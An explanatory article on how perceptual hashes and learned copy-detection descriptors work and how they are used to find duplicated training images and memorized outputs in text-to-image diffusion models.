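# Perceptual Hashing and Copy Detection for Finding Replicated Training Images in Text-to-Image Models

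## Duplicates, copies and exact matching

Perceptual hashing and copy detection are techniques for recognising when two different image files show the same picture. A program reduces each image to a short code, here called a fingerprint, and compares the fingerprints. Copies of a picture keep similar fingerprints after resizing, recompression or light editing. Online platforms use fingerprints such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA to catch repeat uploads of banned images. Researchers use them to check whether a text-to-image model reproduces pictures from its training data, and developers use them to clean that data before training.

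### How a model comes to memorize an image

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers train it on images paired with captions, mostly gathered from the web. The Nucleus AI Team (2026), in *Nucleus-Image*, used about 1.5 billion such pairs covering 700 million images. Many of these models are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. At each training step the software compresses an image into a smaller array of numbers, the latent *x*, and mixes it with random noise ε:

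$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The factor ᾱ runs from 1 (no noise) down towards 0 (almost nothing but noise). The network receives the noisy latent and the caption and predicts the noise. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, which is the squared error of that prediction. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and a prompt and removes the predicted noise in steps.

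Memorization can occur when a network learns to predict the noise too accurately for a single image-caption pair. At the highest noise levels, the latent holds almost no trace of the image, so a network that still predicts the noise accurately must be using the caption to infer the picture. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) shows mathematically that if the loss on a training pair is low enough, and the network's predictions are optimal and bounded, then the pair's prompt makes the network predict the training image with high probability at the first denoising step. Different random starts, which normally give different pictures, then keep giving the same one. An image that occurs many times in the training set takes part in many more training steps, and *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) reports that such images are orders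 of magnitude more likely to be memorized.

### Two audits

Repeating images in the training data increases memorization, so auditors check both the training set and the model's outputs. A training-set audit looks for exact duplicates and near-duplicates. Two images are near-duplicates if they derive from the same source picture through edits such as resizing, cropping or recolouring. An output audit looks for near-replicas, which are generated images that reproduce all or a substantial part of a training image with small differences.

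Developers check training sets for repeated images partly so that the model will copy fewer of them in its output. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) lists lower memorization risk as a reason for removing repeated images. Researchers also use repeated images to choose prompts when they test a model's output for copies. Nasr and colleagues first looked for repeated images in the training set of Stable Diffusion, an openly released model, and then used the captions of the most repeated ones as prompts.

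Audits of training data and of model outputs can use the same fingerprints, but mistakes have different consequences. A false match in a training set makes the developer discard one usable image, which hardly matters when hundreds of millions remain. In an output audit, a false match is counted as copying that never happened. A missed pair leaves a repeated image in the training data, while in an output audit it makes the model look more original than it is.

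### Exact matching

The simplest test for a duplicate is whether two files agree byte for byte. Software checks this with a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length, such as 128 bits for MD5 or 256 bits for SHA-256. The auditor hashes every file once and looks for repeated strings, which avoids comparing the files pair by pair. Two different files almost never share a hash by accident.

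The same design makes these hashes miss altered copies. NIST, the US standards agency, specifies in its standard for these functions that any change to the input, even to one pixel, will very probably produce a different hash. The hash can also change when every pixel stays the same. *Dataset Collections* (2026), a study of overlap between medical image datasets, lists changes of metadata, compression and file encoding among those that defeat MD5 and SHA. Looking for similar hashes doesn't help, because a one-pixel edit flips about half of the 256 bits of a SHA-256 hash, and the hashes of two unrelated photographs differ by about as much.

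Comparing web addresses takes even less computation. It suits collections such as those of the non-profit LAION, which consist of links and captions rather than images. To build *MONET*, an open training set of 103.8 million images, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) removed repeated addresses before using fingerprints. But comparing addresses misses copies of a photograph on different websites, because each copy has its own address.

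Exact matching does its job when the auditor wants known files. LAION (2024) cleaned its collection of about five billion image links by checking it against lists of link and image hashes from child-protection organisations, and removed 2,236 links, a figure quoted in 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online*. When the aim is to find all repeats, the loss depends on the collection:

- Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, put the files with identical MD5 hashes at around 500 million in LAION-2B, the two-billion-image set behind Stable Diffusion. Near-duplicates of all kinds made up almost a third of the set, about 700 million images by the estimate that *VL-Dedup* (2026) cites. Exact matching would therefore leave some 200 million in place.
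- In a typical part of its web crawl, the Nucleus AI Team removed 3 to 5% of records by SHA-256 and a further 8% or so with a perceptual hash.
- *Scoring, Not Learning* (2026) checked 400 pairs of retail product photographs that MD5 had missed and a perceptual hash had joined. Their median pixel correlation was 0.9996, which points to one photograph saved twice.
- *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) found much less to gain. An exact rule removed 42,493 samples from a training set of image captions, and a relaxed rule removed 45,371, or about 7% more.

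The last case is a reason not to assume that exact matching always misses most duplicates. Its data came from research benchmarks, where people probably share the same files unchanged. Web crawls, by contrast, collect images that many sites have resized and saved again.

Exact matching does not work for auditing a model's outputs. A 512 by 512 pixel colour image consists of 786,432 numbers. For a byte-for-byte match, the model would have to get every one of them right, starting from random noise, and the software would then have to save the result with the original file's compression settings and metadata. When prompted with the name of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz, Stable Diffusion returned a portrait from its training set that Nasr and colleagues call nearly identical to the original. The root-mean-square difference between the pixel values was 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8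 steps on a 255-step brightness scale. A viewer would see the same photograph, but the two files' hashes would have nothing in common. An exact-match audit therefore finds almost nothing however many images the model has memorized, so a result of zero is not evidence that the outputs are original.

### Degrees of copying

If copies don't have to match byte for byte, a

 definition has to set how much resemblance is enough. *The 2021 Image Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (Douze, Tolias and colleagues, 2021) describes nested levels of similarity, from bit-identical files through edited copies to pictures of the same object and then of the same kind of object. Work on image generators needs a few more levels. The right-hand column of the table applies the criterion from *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues, 2022), which counts two images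 as copies if and only if they come from the same two-dimensional source image.

| Degree | Example | Same 2D source? |
|---|---|---|
| Identical file | One photograph downloaded twice from the same server | Yes |
| Re-encoded or resized file | The photograph saved again as a smaller JPEG | Yes |
| Crop or recolouring | The photograph trimmed to a square and turned black and white | Yes |
| Partial copy | The dog from the photograph pasted onto a beach | Yes, for the dog |
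| Same layout, changed details | A shop's picture of a furnished room with the carpet in another colour | Yes, for the unchanged part, if both began as one photograph |
| Same subject, another photo | Two portraits of one politician from different events | No |
| Same style | A new harbour scene in the manner of Monet | No |

Exact matching covers only the first row. The criterion covers every row down through partial copies and some of the next row, but it excludes a second photograph of the same subject, however alike the two look. Douze and colleagues mention one awkward case, a picture that someone prints out and photographs. The source image is the same, but the new file records a physical object in space. Pizzi and colleagues note that looser definitions would also match neighbouring frames of a video.

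The row about layouts is important for image generators. Webster found that Stable Diffusion often reproduced a training picture largely intact except in one fixed region, and named the results template verbatims. The carpet is one example. Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025), in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, traced many such pictures to online shops that print designs to order. The shop's software lays each new design over a stock photograph of a T-shirt or a shower curtain, which puts many pictures on the web that are identical outside the printed area. A training-set audit that compares whole images can treat them as different pictures, even though the model is trained on the same background many times.

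The criterion does not fit generated images exactly, because nobody edited a training file to make them. Whether an output "comes from the same source" as a training image depends on what happened inside the model, which an auditor has to infer from the resemblance. Researchers have defined copies differently. Nasr and colleagues counted only near-identical whole images. They excluded a perfectly recognisable generated portrait of Barack Obama because its distance to every training image was above 0.3, about ten times that of the Lotz portrait. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2022) uses a broader definition, under which an output is a copy if it contains an object, in the foreground or background, that appears identically in a training image, apart from small variations of the kind that routine image edits produce. This definition includes partial copies,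 such as pictures pieced together from several sources. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues also found objects that matched a training object in meaning but not pixel by pixel, which fit the definition poorly.

Neither definition covers style. Somepalli and colleagues excluded it because they considered it highly subjective and not usually treated as infringement. However, *Copyright Infringement Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Differential Privacy* (2025) includes imitation of an artist's style, such as Van Gogh's or Monet's, in its scale of resemblance. Two correct audits of the same model can therefore report very different amounts of copying.

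### Measuring a match

Comparing two fingerprints gives a number, and the auditor declares a match when that number passes a chosen threshold. For perceptual hashes, which consist of bits, the number is the Hamming distance, the count of positions in which two hashes differ. A lower distance means the hashes are more alike. The hashes 10110100 and 10010110 differ in the third and seventh positions, so their distance is 2.

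Descriptors are fingerprints made of real numbers, which a trained neural network computes. The usual comparison for them is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25, or 0.96. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction and 0 means they are at a right angle, so a higher value means they are more alike.

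Three more numbers measure how well a detector performs at a given threshold. Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 generated images, of which 100 are near-replicas, and the detector flags 120 images, 80 of them correctly.

- Precision is the share of flagged images that are real copies: 80 of 120, or 0.67.
- Recall is the share of real copies that the detector flags: 80 of 100, or 0.80.
- The false-positive rate is the share of non-copies that it flags by mistake: 40 of 9,900, or 0.4%.

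The false-positive rate looks harmless here only because the collection is small. With the same 100 near-replicas among a million images, a rate of 0.4% would produce about 4,000 false matches, and the same detector's precision would drop to 0.02. Douze and colleagues explain that services searching very large collections therefore accept only high-confidence matches and tolerate low recall.

Published detectors can perform much worse than the hypothetical one. Yarkoni and colleagues tested BE-PRSS, a method for detecting memorized outputs, on images generated from shop-template prompts. It had a precision of 0.520, a recall of 0.722 and an overall accuracy of 0.595, which together imply a false-positive rate of about one half.

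Auditors often apply the measures in sequence, starting with the strictest. *ViCo* (2026), a paper on reproducing charts as code, used three passes to remove training charts that also occurred in its test sets: identical MD5 hashes, then a Hamming distance of at most 4 between perceptual hashes, then a cosine similarity of at least 0.88 between CLIP descriptors. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, responds more to what a picture shows than to where it came from, so the third pass also caught charts that merely had a similar layout.

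## How a perceptual hash is computed

A perceptual hash discards most of an image before it produces any bits, and what it discards determines which edits it tolerates. In *Using Perceptual Hashing for Targeted Content Scanning*, Twenning, Baier and Göbel (2023) describe the steps that most methods share. The software shrinks and simplifies the image, extracts numbers that describe it, and converts those numbers into a fixed-length string of bits.

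Perceptual hashing comes from police work and content moderation. Investigators kept finding the same child abuse images in slightly altered files, which cryptographic hashes cannot match. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, estimated that Australian law enforcement staff had to view known material hundreds of thousands of times a year. A shared list of hashes lets a platform block a known picture without storing it. Farid (2021), in *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing*, says the purpose is to limit the redistribution of harmful content. The designers therefore focused on the changes files undergo as they circulate, such as a new format, a smaller size or an added logo.

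### pHash step by step

pHash is probably the best-known perceptual hash without a commercial owner. The version that Aubin and colleagues ran on MONET starts by turning colour into brightness. A common formula for the grey value *Y* of a pixel with red, green and blue values from 0 to 255 is

$$Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$$

*gopdq* (2026), a Go implementation of the PDQ hash, uses these weights to convert the image to greyscale. After this step the hash no longer depends on hue. A dark red with *R* = 97 and a pure blue with *B* = 255 both become the grey value 29, so a pattern in those two colours disappears.

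Next, the software shrinks the image to 32 by 32 pixels, ignoring its original proportions. With a 512 by 512 image, each new pixel can average 256 old ones. That cuts random pixel noise by a factor of 16, the square root of 256, and removes small text and fine texture. Copies at different resolutions become almost the same, and so do stretched copies.

The third step is the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites the picture as a sum of wave patterns. Each pattern has smooth light and dark bands that run across the image, down it or both. The transform gives each pattern a coefficient, a number that measures how well the picture's light and dark areas match those bands. A photograph with a bright sky above dark land has a large coefficient for the pattern that is light at the top and dark at the bottom. Turning the photograph upside down reverses the sign of that coefficient.

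JPEG compression applies this transform to blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, for which *DynaFilter* (2026), a paper on filtering satellite images, gives the formula. On pHash's larger grid it becomes

$$F(u,v)=C(u)\,C(v)\sum_{x=0}^{31}\sum_{y=0}^{31} f(x,y)\cos\!\left[\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{64}\right]\cos\!\left[\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{64}\right]$$

Here *f*(*x*, *y*) is the grey value in column *x* and row *y*, and *C* is a fixed scaling factor. *u* and *v*, which run from 0 to 31, are the numbers of half-waves across and down the image. *F*(0, 0), the coefficient of the pattern without bands, is proportional to the average brightness.

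The software then keeps only the 8 by 8 block of coefficients with the lowest *u* and *v*, which is 64 out of 1,024. These describe the broad layout of light and dark, and the rest describe finer detail. The low frequencies usually hold most of the image's energy (the sum of the squared coefficients). *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the example of an 8 by 8 block that straddles a sharp edge, where the 4 lowest-frequency coefficients of the 64 hold 83.1% of the energy and the 16 lowest hold 92.4%. JPEG saves space mainly by coarsening or deleting high-frequency coefficients. It works on small blocks of the full-size image rather than on the shrunken whole, but pHash doesn't use the detail it removes, so recompression barely affects the hash.

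Finally, the software finds the median of the 64 coefficients and writes 1 for each coefficient above it and 0 for the rest. Because the bits don't record how far each coefficient lies from the median, a small change to the image alters the hash only if it moves a coefficient across the median.

The median rule also gives every hash 32 ones and 32 zeros, unless some coefficients are tied. The distance between two such hashes is 64 minus twice the number of ones they share, so it is always even. Dalins and colleagues saw the same effect in PDQ, which also uses a median. When they changed the file format of 225,887 images, no hash changed by exactly one bit.

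Programs called pHash do not all compute the hash in the same way. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes one that first smooths the image over 7-by-7-pixel squares, leaves out the lowest-frequency row and column of coefficients, and compares the rest with their average. Leaving out *F*(0, 0) makes sense when the cut-off is an average, because one very large value would raise the average but hardly change a median. Hashes from the two versions are not comparable, so an auditor has to hash the queries and the gallery with the same software.

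### Brightness, contrast and recolouring

Suppose someone edits an image by changing every grey value *f* to *af* + *b*. The number *b* makes the image lighter or darker, and the positive number *a* raises or lowers the contrast. Each DCT coefficient is a weighted sum of grey values. The new coefficient is therefore *a* times the old one, plus *b* times the coefficient of a completely uniform image. In a uniform image, the light and dark halves of every wave cancel, so all coefficients except *F*(0, 0) are zero. This leaves

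$$F'(u,v)=a\,F(u,v)\quad\text{for all }(u,v)\neq(0,0)$$

Multiplying 63 coefficients by the same positive number does not change their order. *F*(0, 0) also changes with *b*, but it stays above the median because grey values are never negative, which makes it almost always the largest of the 64 coefficients. In theory, then, no bit changes, but in practice a few can because image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255. Strong brightening turns several light shades into the same white, which can move coefficients that were close to the median to the other side of it.

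A single row of four pixels is enough to show the arithmetic. The table omits the scaling factor *C*, uses the matching one-dimensional transform, and sets each bit by comparing its coefficient with the median of all four.

| Edit | Pixels | Coefficients | Hash | Bits changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 40, 80, 60 | 190, −61.5, −35.4, 17.8 | 1001 | – |
| 20 added to each pixel | 30, 60, 100, 80 | 270, −61.5, −35.4, 17.8 | 1001 | 0 |
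| Every value doubled | 20, 80, 160, 120 | 380, −123.0, −70.7, 35.6 | 1001 | 0 |
| Photographic negative | 245, 215, 175, 195 | 830, 61.5, 35.4, −17.8 | 1100 | 2 |
| Shifted left, 30 enters | 40, 80, 60, 30 | 210, 16.9, −49.5, −14.7 | 1100 | 2 |
| Mirrored | 60, 80, 40, 10 | 190, 61.5, −35.4, −17.8 | 1100 | 2 |

The last three hashes agree only because the code is so short. The first bit is always 1 and exactly one of the other three is 1, so only three hashes are possible. With 64 bits, the same rule allows about 9 × 10¹⁷ hashes.

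Recolouring changes more bits of the hash when it changes which areas are light and which are dark. The greyscale formula gives pure red a value of 76 and pure blue a value of 29, so a red car is lighter than a blue wall behind it. Swapping the two colours makes the car darker than the wall, and the coefficients that come from this contrast change sign. A photographic negative reverses every contrast, so all coefficients except *F*(0, 0) change sign, which reverses the ranking of the other 63. The top 31 fall below the median and the bottom 31 rise above it, so 62 of the 64 bits change. A sepia tint changes few bits or none because it keeps light areas lighter than dark ones.

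Each coefficient sums contributions from all the pixels, so a logo in the corner changes every coefficient a little, and a large pasted object changes them a lot. Aubin and colleagues accordingly list small overlays, along with resizing and mild recompression, among the edits that pHash tolerates, and colour shifts, crops and flips among those it is sensitive to.

### Crops, rotations and mirror images

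The wave patterns have fixed positions in the frame, so moving the picture within the frame changes the coefficients. After a crop, the software stretches the remaining image over the same 32 by 32 grid, and nearly every detail falls on a different part of each wave. The shift matters more for shorter waves, and the wavelength is 2/*u* of the image's width. If someone trims 5% from each side, a detail that was 5% in from the left moves to the edge. That is one fortieth of a wavelength for *u* = 1, but more than a sixth for *u* = 7, the finest wave that pHash keeps. All the coefficients change, but the bits for the finer waves are likely to flip first.

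A rotation also moves details, and those near the edges move furthest. Rotating a square image by 5° shifts the middle of each side by about 4.4% of the width, much like the crop. pHash's *Design & Validation*, a page by the hash's developers, lists small rotations among the minor distortions that the hash survives. A larger rotation mixes the horizontal and vertical waves and adds blank corners that contribute to every coefficient.

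For a mirror image, the effect on the coefficients is exact. Mirroring swaps column *x* with column 31 − *x*, and

$$\cos\!\left[\frac{(2(31-x)+1)u\pi}{64}\right]=(-1)^u\cos\!\left[\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{64}\right]$$

Mirroring an image changes the sign of the coefficients with an odd *u* and leaves the rest unchanged, as the last row of the table shows on a small scale. Half of the 64 coefficients that pHash keeps have an odd *u*, and the median is usually close to zero, so about 32 bits flip. Two unrelated images also differ in about 32 bits on average, so the Hamming distance cannot distinguish a mirrored copy from a different picture.

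However, the hash still contains the information needed to match a mirrored image. In *Beyond Hamming Distance*, McKeown (2025) hashed 20,000 Flickr photographs and edited versions of them, and recorded which bits still helped to match them. After mirroring, useful and useless bits alternated in bars, as the formula predicts. McKeown then compared the same hashes in other ways that took the positions of the differing bits into account, and could remove the weakness to mirroring completely.

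### A difference hash by hand

A difference hash, or dHash, skips the transform and compares neighbouring pixels. The full version shrinks a greyscale image to 9 columns by 8 rows and compares the 8 pairs of neighbours in each row, which gives 64 bits. Ofcom describes a version that writes 1 if the left pixel is brighter, whereas the example here writes 1 if the right one is. Both rules give the same distances as long as every image is hashed with the same rule.

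Take an image that is only 4 pixels wide and 3 high:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| 90 | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| 20 | 25 | 60 | 95 |

In the first row, 40 is brighter than 10 and 80 is brighter than 40, but 60 is darker than 80, so the bits are 110. The other rows give 001 and 111.

| Version | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Bits changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 110 | 001 | 111 | – |
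| 20 added to every value | 110 | 001 | 111 | 0 of 9 |
| Shifted one column left, with 30, 80 and 70 entering at the right | 100 | 011 | 110 | 3 of 9 |
| Mirrored | 100 | 011 | 000 | 5 of 9 |

Adding 20 to every value doesn't change any bits, because each bit depends only on which of two neighbours is brighter. Any adjustment of the small grid that keeps lighter values lighter also leaves the bits unchanged, including the curved brightness adjustments in photo editors. For pHash, only straight-line changes of the form *af* + *b* keep the ranking exactly the same.

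Shifting the image moves each bit one place to the left, so a bit changes where it differed from its right-hand neighbour or where new content enters at the edge. The third row gets steadily brighter, so its only change is at the right-hand end, where 70 follows 95. A soft gradient can shift quite far with little effect on its difference hash, while the same shift changes many bits in the hash of a busy texture.

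Mirroring reverses the order of the bits in each row and flips every bit, because the brighter neighbour switches sides. The third row, a steady gradient, changes most, from 111 to 000.

### Averages, blocks and wavelets

The average hash, or aHash, is simpler still. It shrinks the image to 8 by 8 greyscale pixels and compares each pixel with the mean of all 64. A uniform change in brightness shifts the pixels and the mean together, so the bits stay the same. But one strongly altered area can move the mean and flip bits elsewhere. In the 12-pixel image above, the mean is 52.5. If a white sticker changes the 10 in the top left corner to 250, the mean rises to 72.5. This flips the sticker's bit and the bits of three unchanged pixels, whose values are 60, 60 and 70. The same sticker changes only one of the difference hash's nine bits.

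Other recipes replace the mean or the grid with something else:

| Hash | What the software measures | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Block-mean hash | The mean brightness of each block, compared with the median of all the block means | 256 bits in the Blockhash program |
| Wavelet hash (wHash) | Coefficients of short, localised waves, compared with their median or average | 64 bits |
| Colour hash | The proportions of different colours | 44 bits |
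| Marr wavelet hash | Edges, and corners in particular | 576 bits |
| Radial hash | How much brightness varies along 180 lines through the centre | Numbers, not bits, compared by correlation |

The lengths in the first three rows come from *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (McKeown and Buchanan, 2022), which lists them for widely used programs. The pHash software library includes the other two hashes and a version of the block-mean hash.

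The block-mean hash is steadier than an average hash because it uses the median as its cut-off, and altering a single block can move the median by at most one place in the ranking of blocks. *Dataset Collections* also uses the median instead of the mean to hash three-dimensional medical scans. Its software shrinks each scan to 16 by 16 by 16 values and compares each value with the median, producing a 4,096-bit hash.

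pHash uses cosine waves that each extend across the whole picture, while wavelet hashing (wHash) uses wavelets that each cover only part of it. An opaque logo therefore changes a few wavelet coefficients strongly and hardly affects the others. Ofcom expects wHash to handle that kind of edit better than pHash, and pHash to do better with faint changes across the whole picture, such as compression noise.

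The distinction is supported by an experiment in which McKeown covered the top left quarter of every photograph with the same picture, so that the bits depending on that quarter were no longer useful for telling the photographs apart. In the average hash, these bits formed a solid block in the top left corner, and the wavelet hash showed similar local patterns. In pHash, they formed a tartan pattern across the whole hash. An auditor looking for partial copies could, in principle, ignore the affected corner of an average hash. This wouldn't work for pHash, because the affected bits are spread throughout it.

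The colour hash ignores where colours appear in an image. Mirroring an image does not change its proportions of colours, but unrelated images can easily have the same proportions. In a collection of a million Flickr photographs, McKeown and Buchanan found three colour hashes that each belonged to more than 20,000 images.

### PDQ

Facebook released PDQ in 2019. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) credits pHash as an inspiration for PDQ, although Facebook's engineers wrote the software from scratch. Twenning and colleagues consider the two methods very similar. PDQ reduces the greyscale image to 64 by 64 pixels, using a filter that gives every original pixel some weight. It then applies the DCT, keeps a 16 by 16 block of low-frequency coefficients and compares each coefficient with the block's median to produce 256 bits.

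PDQ's hash is four times as long as pHash's, so it can tell more pictures apart, but the extra bits come from finer waves. If 5% is trimmed from each side of a picture, details at the edge move by more than a third of a wavelength in the finest waves PDQ keeps, compared with about a sixth in pHash. Light areas then begin to fall where the wave is dark. The extra bits therefore help more with avoiding false matches than with recognising crops.

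PDQ also gives each image a quality score from 0 to 100, based on how much brightness varies between neighbouring parts of the reduced image. A plain background with a single line of text scores low. Nearly all of its coefficients are close to zero, so tiny differences determine which exceed the median. This makes the hash unstable, and unrelated plain images are more likely to collide. The *gopdq* documentation advises discarding results that score below 50. In a training-set audit, the hash is therefore unreliable for images such as blank product backgrounds and simple logos.

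To match mirrored and rotated copies, PDQ can produce eight hashes per picture. *Python bindings for Facebook's PDQ hash* lists the original, rotations by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, two flips, and two combinations of a rotation with a flip. The software computes the transform only once because it reuses the same coefficients for all eight hashes. Mirroring changes the signs of alternate coefficients, and a quarter-turn swaps rows with columns and changes some signs.

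These variants don't help with a 15° rotation or a crop. Dalins and colleagues warn that comparing eight hashes instead of one also takes more time and makes chance matches more likely. For mirror images, McKeown describes an alternative method that flips every picture before hashing so that its darkest corner is at the top left. All mirrored versions then produce the same hash if one corner is clearly the darkest.

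Dalins and colleagues also timed PDQ on a laptop. It took around 0.08 seconds for most images, while MD5 finished 90% of files within 0.02 seconds. PDQ is slower because it has to decode the picture and process its pixels, whereas MD5 only reads the file. Hashing two billion images at 0.08 seconds per image would take a single process about five years, so an audit of that size has to divide the work among many processors.

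### PhotoDNA

Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA in 2009, and it became the standard tool for finding known images of child abuse. Microsoft has never published the full algorithm. According to its public descriptions, the software converts the image to black and white, divides it into squares and measures the shading in each. Ofcom adds that the measurements reflect the strength of brightness gradients (edges) in each square. PhotoDNA is therefore closer to the block and difference hashes than to pHash.

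Police forces can use PhotoDNA for free, but they must sign a licence, and Microsoft largely limits access to organisations that deal with child abuse material. McKeown and Buchanan left it out of their tests for this reason. A leaked copy has circulated since 2021, but most researchers who audit image datasets use open-source hashes, which others can rerun on the same images.

### NeuralHash

Apple designed NeuralHash to detect known child abuse images on its devices and cloud services, and outlined how it works in 2021. Researchers later extracted the software from an iPhone and worked out the details. The program resizes a colour image to 360 by 360 pixels and rescales the colour values to run from −1 to 1. A neural network then turns the image into a descriptor. Apple trained the network to give similar-looking images descriptors that point in similar directions.

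A second stage turns the descriptor *z* into 96 bits. It uses 96 hyperplanes, which are flat surfaces through the origin that each cut the space of descriptors in two. A list of numbers *w* defines the position of each hyperplane, and its bit records the side on which the descriptor lies:

$$h_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } w_i\cdot z\ge 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For example, the hyperplane with *w* = (1, −1) separates the descriptors (3, 4) and (4, 3), because the products are −1 and 1. The hyperplane with *w* = (1, 1) does not, because both products are 7. If the hyperplanes have random directions, the chance that one of them separates two descriptors is the angle between them divided by 180°. The expected Hamming distance is thus

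$$96\times\frac{\theta}{180^\circ}$$

A cosine similarity of 0.96 corresponds to an angle of about 16°, or roughly 9 differing bits. Descriptors at a right angle differ in 48 bits on average. The bits therefore approximately preserve cosine similarity in much less space.

NeuralHash's tolerance to crops or recolouring depends on what its network learned, so nobody can derive it from the steps of the algorithm, as they can with pHash. McKeown looked for spatial patterns in NeuralHash's hashes after edits to particular parts of the image, but the result resembled noise. A change in one corner did not correspond to any recognisable group of bits.

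Later neural hashes can use pretrained networks. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) converts descriptors from DINOv2 into bits. DINOv2 is a general-purpose vision network whose training makes it insensitive to crops, blurring and colour changes.

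## How learned copy-detection fingerprints work

A neural network can learn from examples which changes to an image it should ignore. Developers edit many images automatically and train the network until the edited versions of a picture get nearly the same descriptor. Researchers studying image generators mostly use SSCD (Self-Supervised Copy Detection), which Pizzi and colleagues developed at Meta AI. Its descriptor for each image is a list of 512 numbers.

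### Pulling copies together

Training requires no human labels, because the software makes its own copies. In each step it takes a batch of *N* images (4,096 for SSCD) and makes two altered versions of each. The network turns every version *i* into a descriptor *z*ᵢ of length 1, so the product of two descriptors is their cosine similarity. Training then lowers a loss called InfoNCE. For a version *i* and its partner *j*, the other version of the same image, the loss is

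$$\ell(i,j)=-\log\frac{e^{\,z_i\cdot z_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{\,z_i\cdot z_k/\tau}}$$

The sum covers every version *k* in the batch except *i*. The fraction is close to 1, and the loss close to 0, only if the partner is clearly more similar to *i* than any other version. To lower the average loss over all pairs, the network has to place partners close together and far from other images.

The temperature τ is a fixed positive number that controls how much the closest look-alikes count. Suppose the partner has a cosine similarity of 0.8, one look-alike has 0.7, and the other 8,189 versions in the batch have 0. With SSCD's τ of 0.05, the look-alike adds almost 150 times as much to the sum as those 8,189 combined. With the τ of 0.1 used in SimCLR, the general-purpose training method that SSCD adapts, the 8,189 add about seven times as much as the look-alike. A low temperature therefore concentrates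 training on the pictures that are easiest to mistake for copies. Large batches also help because they are more likely to contain close look-alikes.

### Which edits the network ignores

The training edits are the network's only information about what counts as a copy. SSCD's full training used these:

| Edit | How often |
|---|---|
| Horizontal flip, random crop, colour change, greyscale | SimCLR's standard settings |
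| Strong blur | 50% |
| Emoji of random size | 20% |
| JPEG compression of random quality | 20% |
| Rotation, half of the time by a multiple of 90° | 10% |
| Text in a random font, size and colour | 10% |
| Blend of two whole images (mixup) | 2.5% |
| Rectangle from one image pasted into another (CutMix) | 2.5% |

The last two edits imitate partial copies, and they require a change to the loss. A blended image matches both of its sources, but plain InfoNCE would count one true match as a wrong answer while rewarding the other. Pizzi and colleagues therefore left the other true matches out of the sum:

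$$\ell_{\text{mix}}(i,j)=-\log\frac{e^{\,z_i\cdot z_j/\tau}}{e^{\,z_i\cdot z_j/\tau}+\sum_{k\notin\hat P_i}e^{\,z_i\cdot z_k/\tau}}$$

Here *P̂*ᵢ is the set that contains image *i* and everything it truly matches.

SSCD broadly tolerates the kinds of edits it was trained on. Because its training included flips, it can recognise a mirrored copy, which pHash cannot distinguish from an unrelated picture. But adding random text to training images also teaches the network to disregard text, and Pizzi and colleagues warn that SSCD is imprecise for images that consist only of text.

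SSCD can also tolerate some edits that weren't in its training. It was somewhat insensitive to text even when trained without it, and a version trained with only SimCLR's edits and strong blur achieved most of the full version's accuracy. This matters for output audits, because no edit in the table redraws a picture as an image generator does. Only tests can show how far SSCD's tolerance extends to redrawn pictures, and some later detectors add generated copies to their training.

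### Spreading descriptors evenly

InfoNCE depends only on the differences between similarities. Suppose one picture has a similarity of 0.9 to its copy and 0.6 to the nearest other image, while a second picture has similarities of 0.5 and 0.2. The gap is 0.3 in both cases, so it has the same effect on the loss. But an auditor who applies a single threshold of 0.55 to the whole collection will accept the wrong image for the first picture and miss the copy of the second.

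SSCD adds a second loss that spreads the descriptors more evenly, so that similarities mean roughly the same everywhere:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{KoLeo}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\Big(\min_{j\notin\hat P_i}\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert\Big)$$

The double bars stand for the straight-line distance between two descriptors, and the minimum picks out the nearest non-copy. The loss is thus minus the mean logarithm of that distance, and lowering it pushes neighbours apart. Because of the logarithm, the push at a distance of 0.1 is ten times as strong as at a distance of 1, so it acts mainly where descriptors are crowded. The name comes from the Kozachenko–Leonenko estimator of entropy, which is a measure of how evenly values are spread. The total loss is

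$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{InfoNCE}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{KoLeo}}$$

SSCD gives its entropy term a weight λ of 30. When Pizzi and colleagues set λ above 40, training became unstable and tended to spread the descriptors evenly without keeping copies together. Without the entropy term, the 512-dimensional descriptors effectively used only about 256 dimensions.

Besides making one threshold work for every image, raising λ from 0 to 30 also improved ranking, which doesn't use a threshold. The true original ranked first for 69.8% of queries, up from 58.6%.

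A classifier works best when all pictures of cats lie close together and far from pictures of dogs, but a copy detector has to keep two different cat photographs as far apart as photographs of a cat and a harbour. Pizzi and colleagues measured this conflict by raising λ in a SimCLR network, which improved copy detection but lowered classification accuracy.

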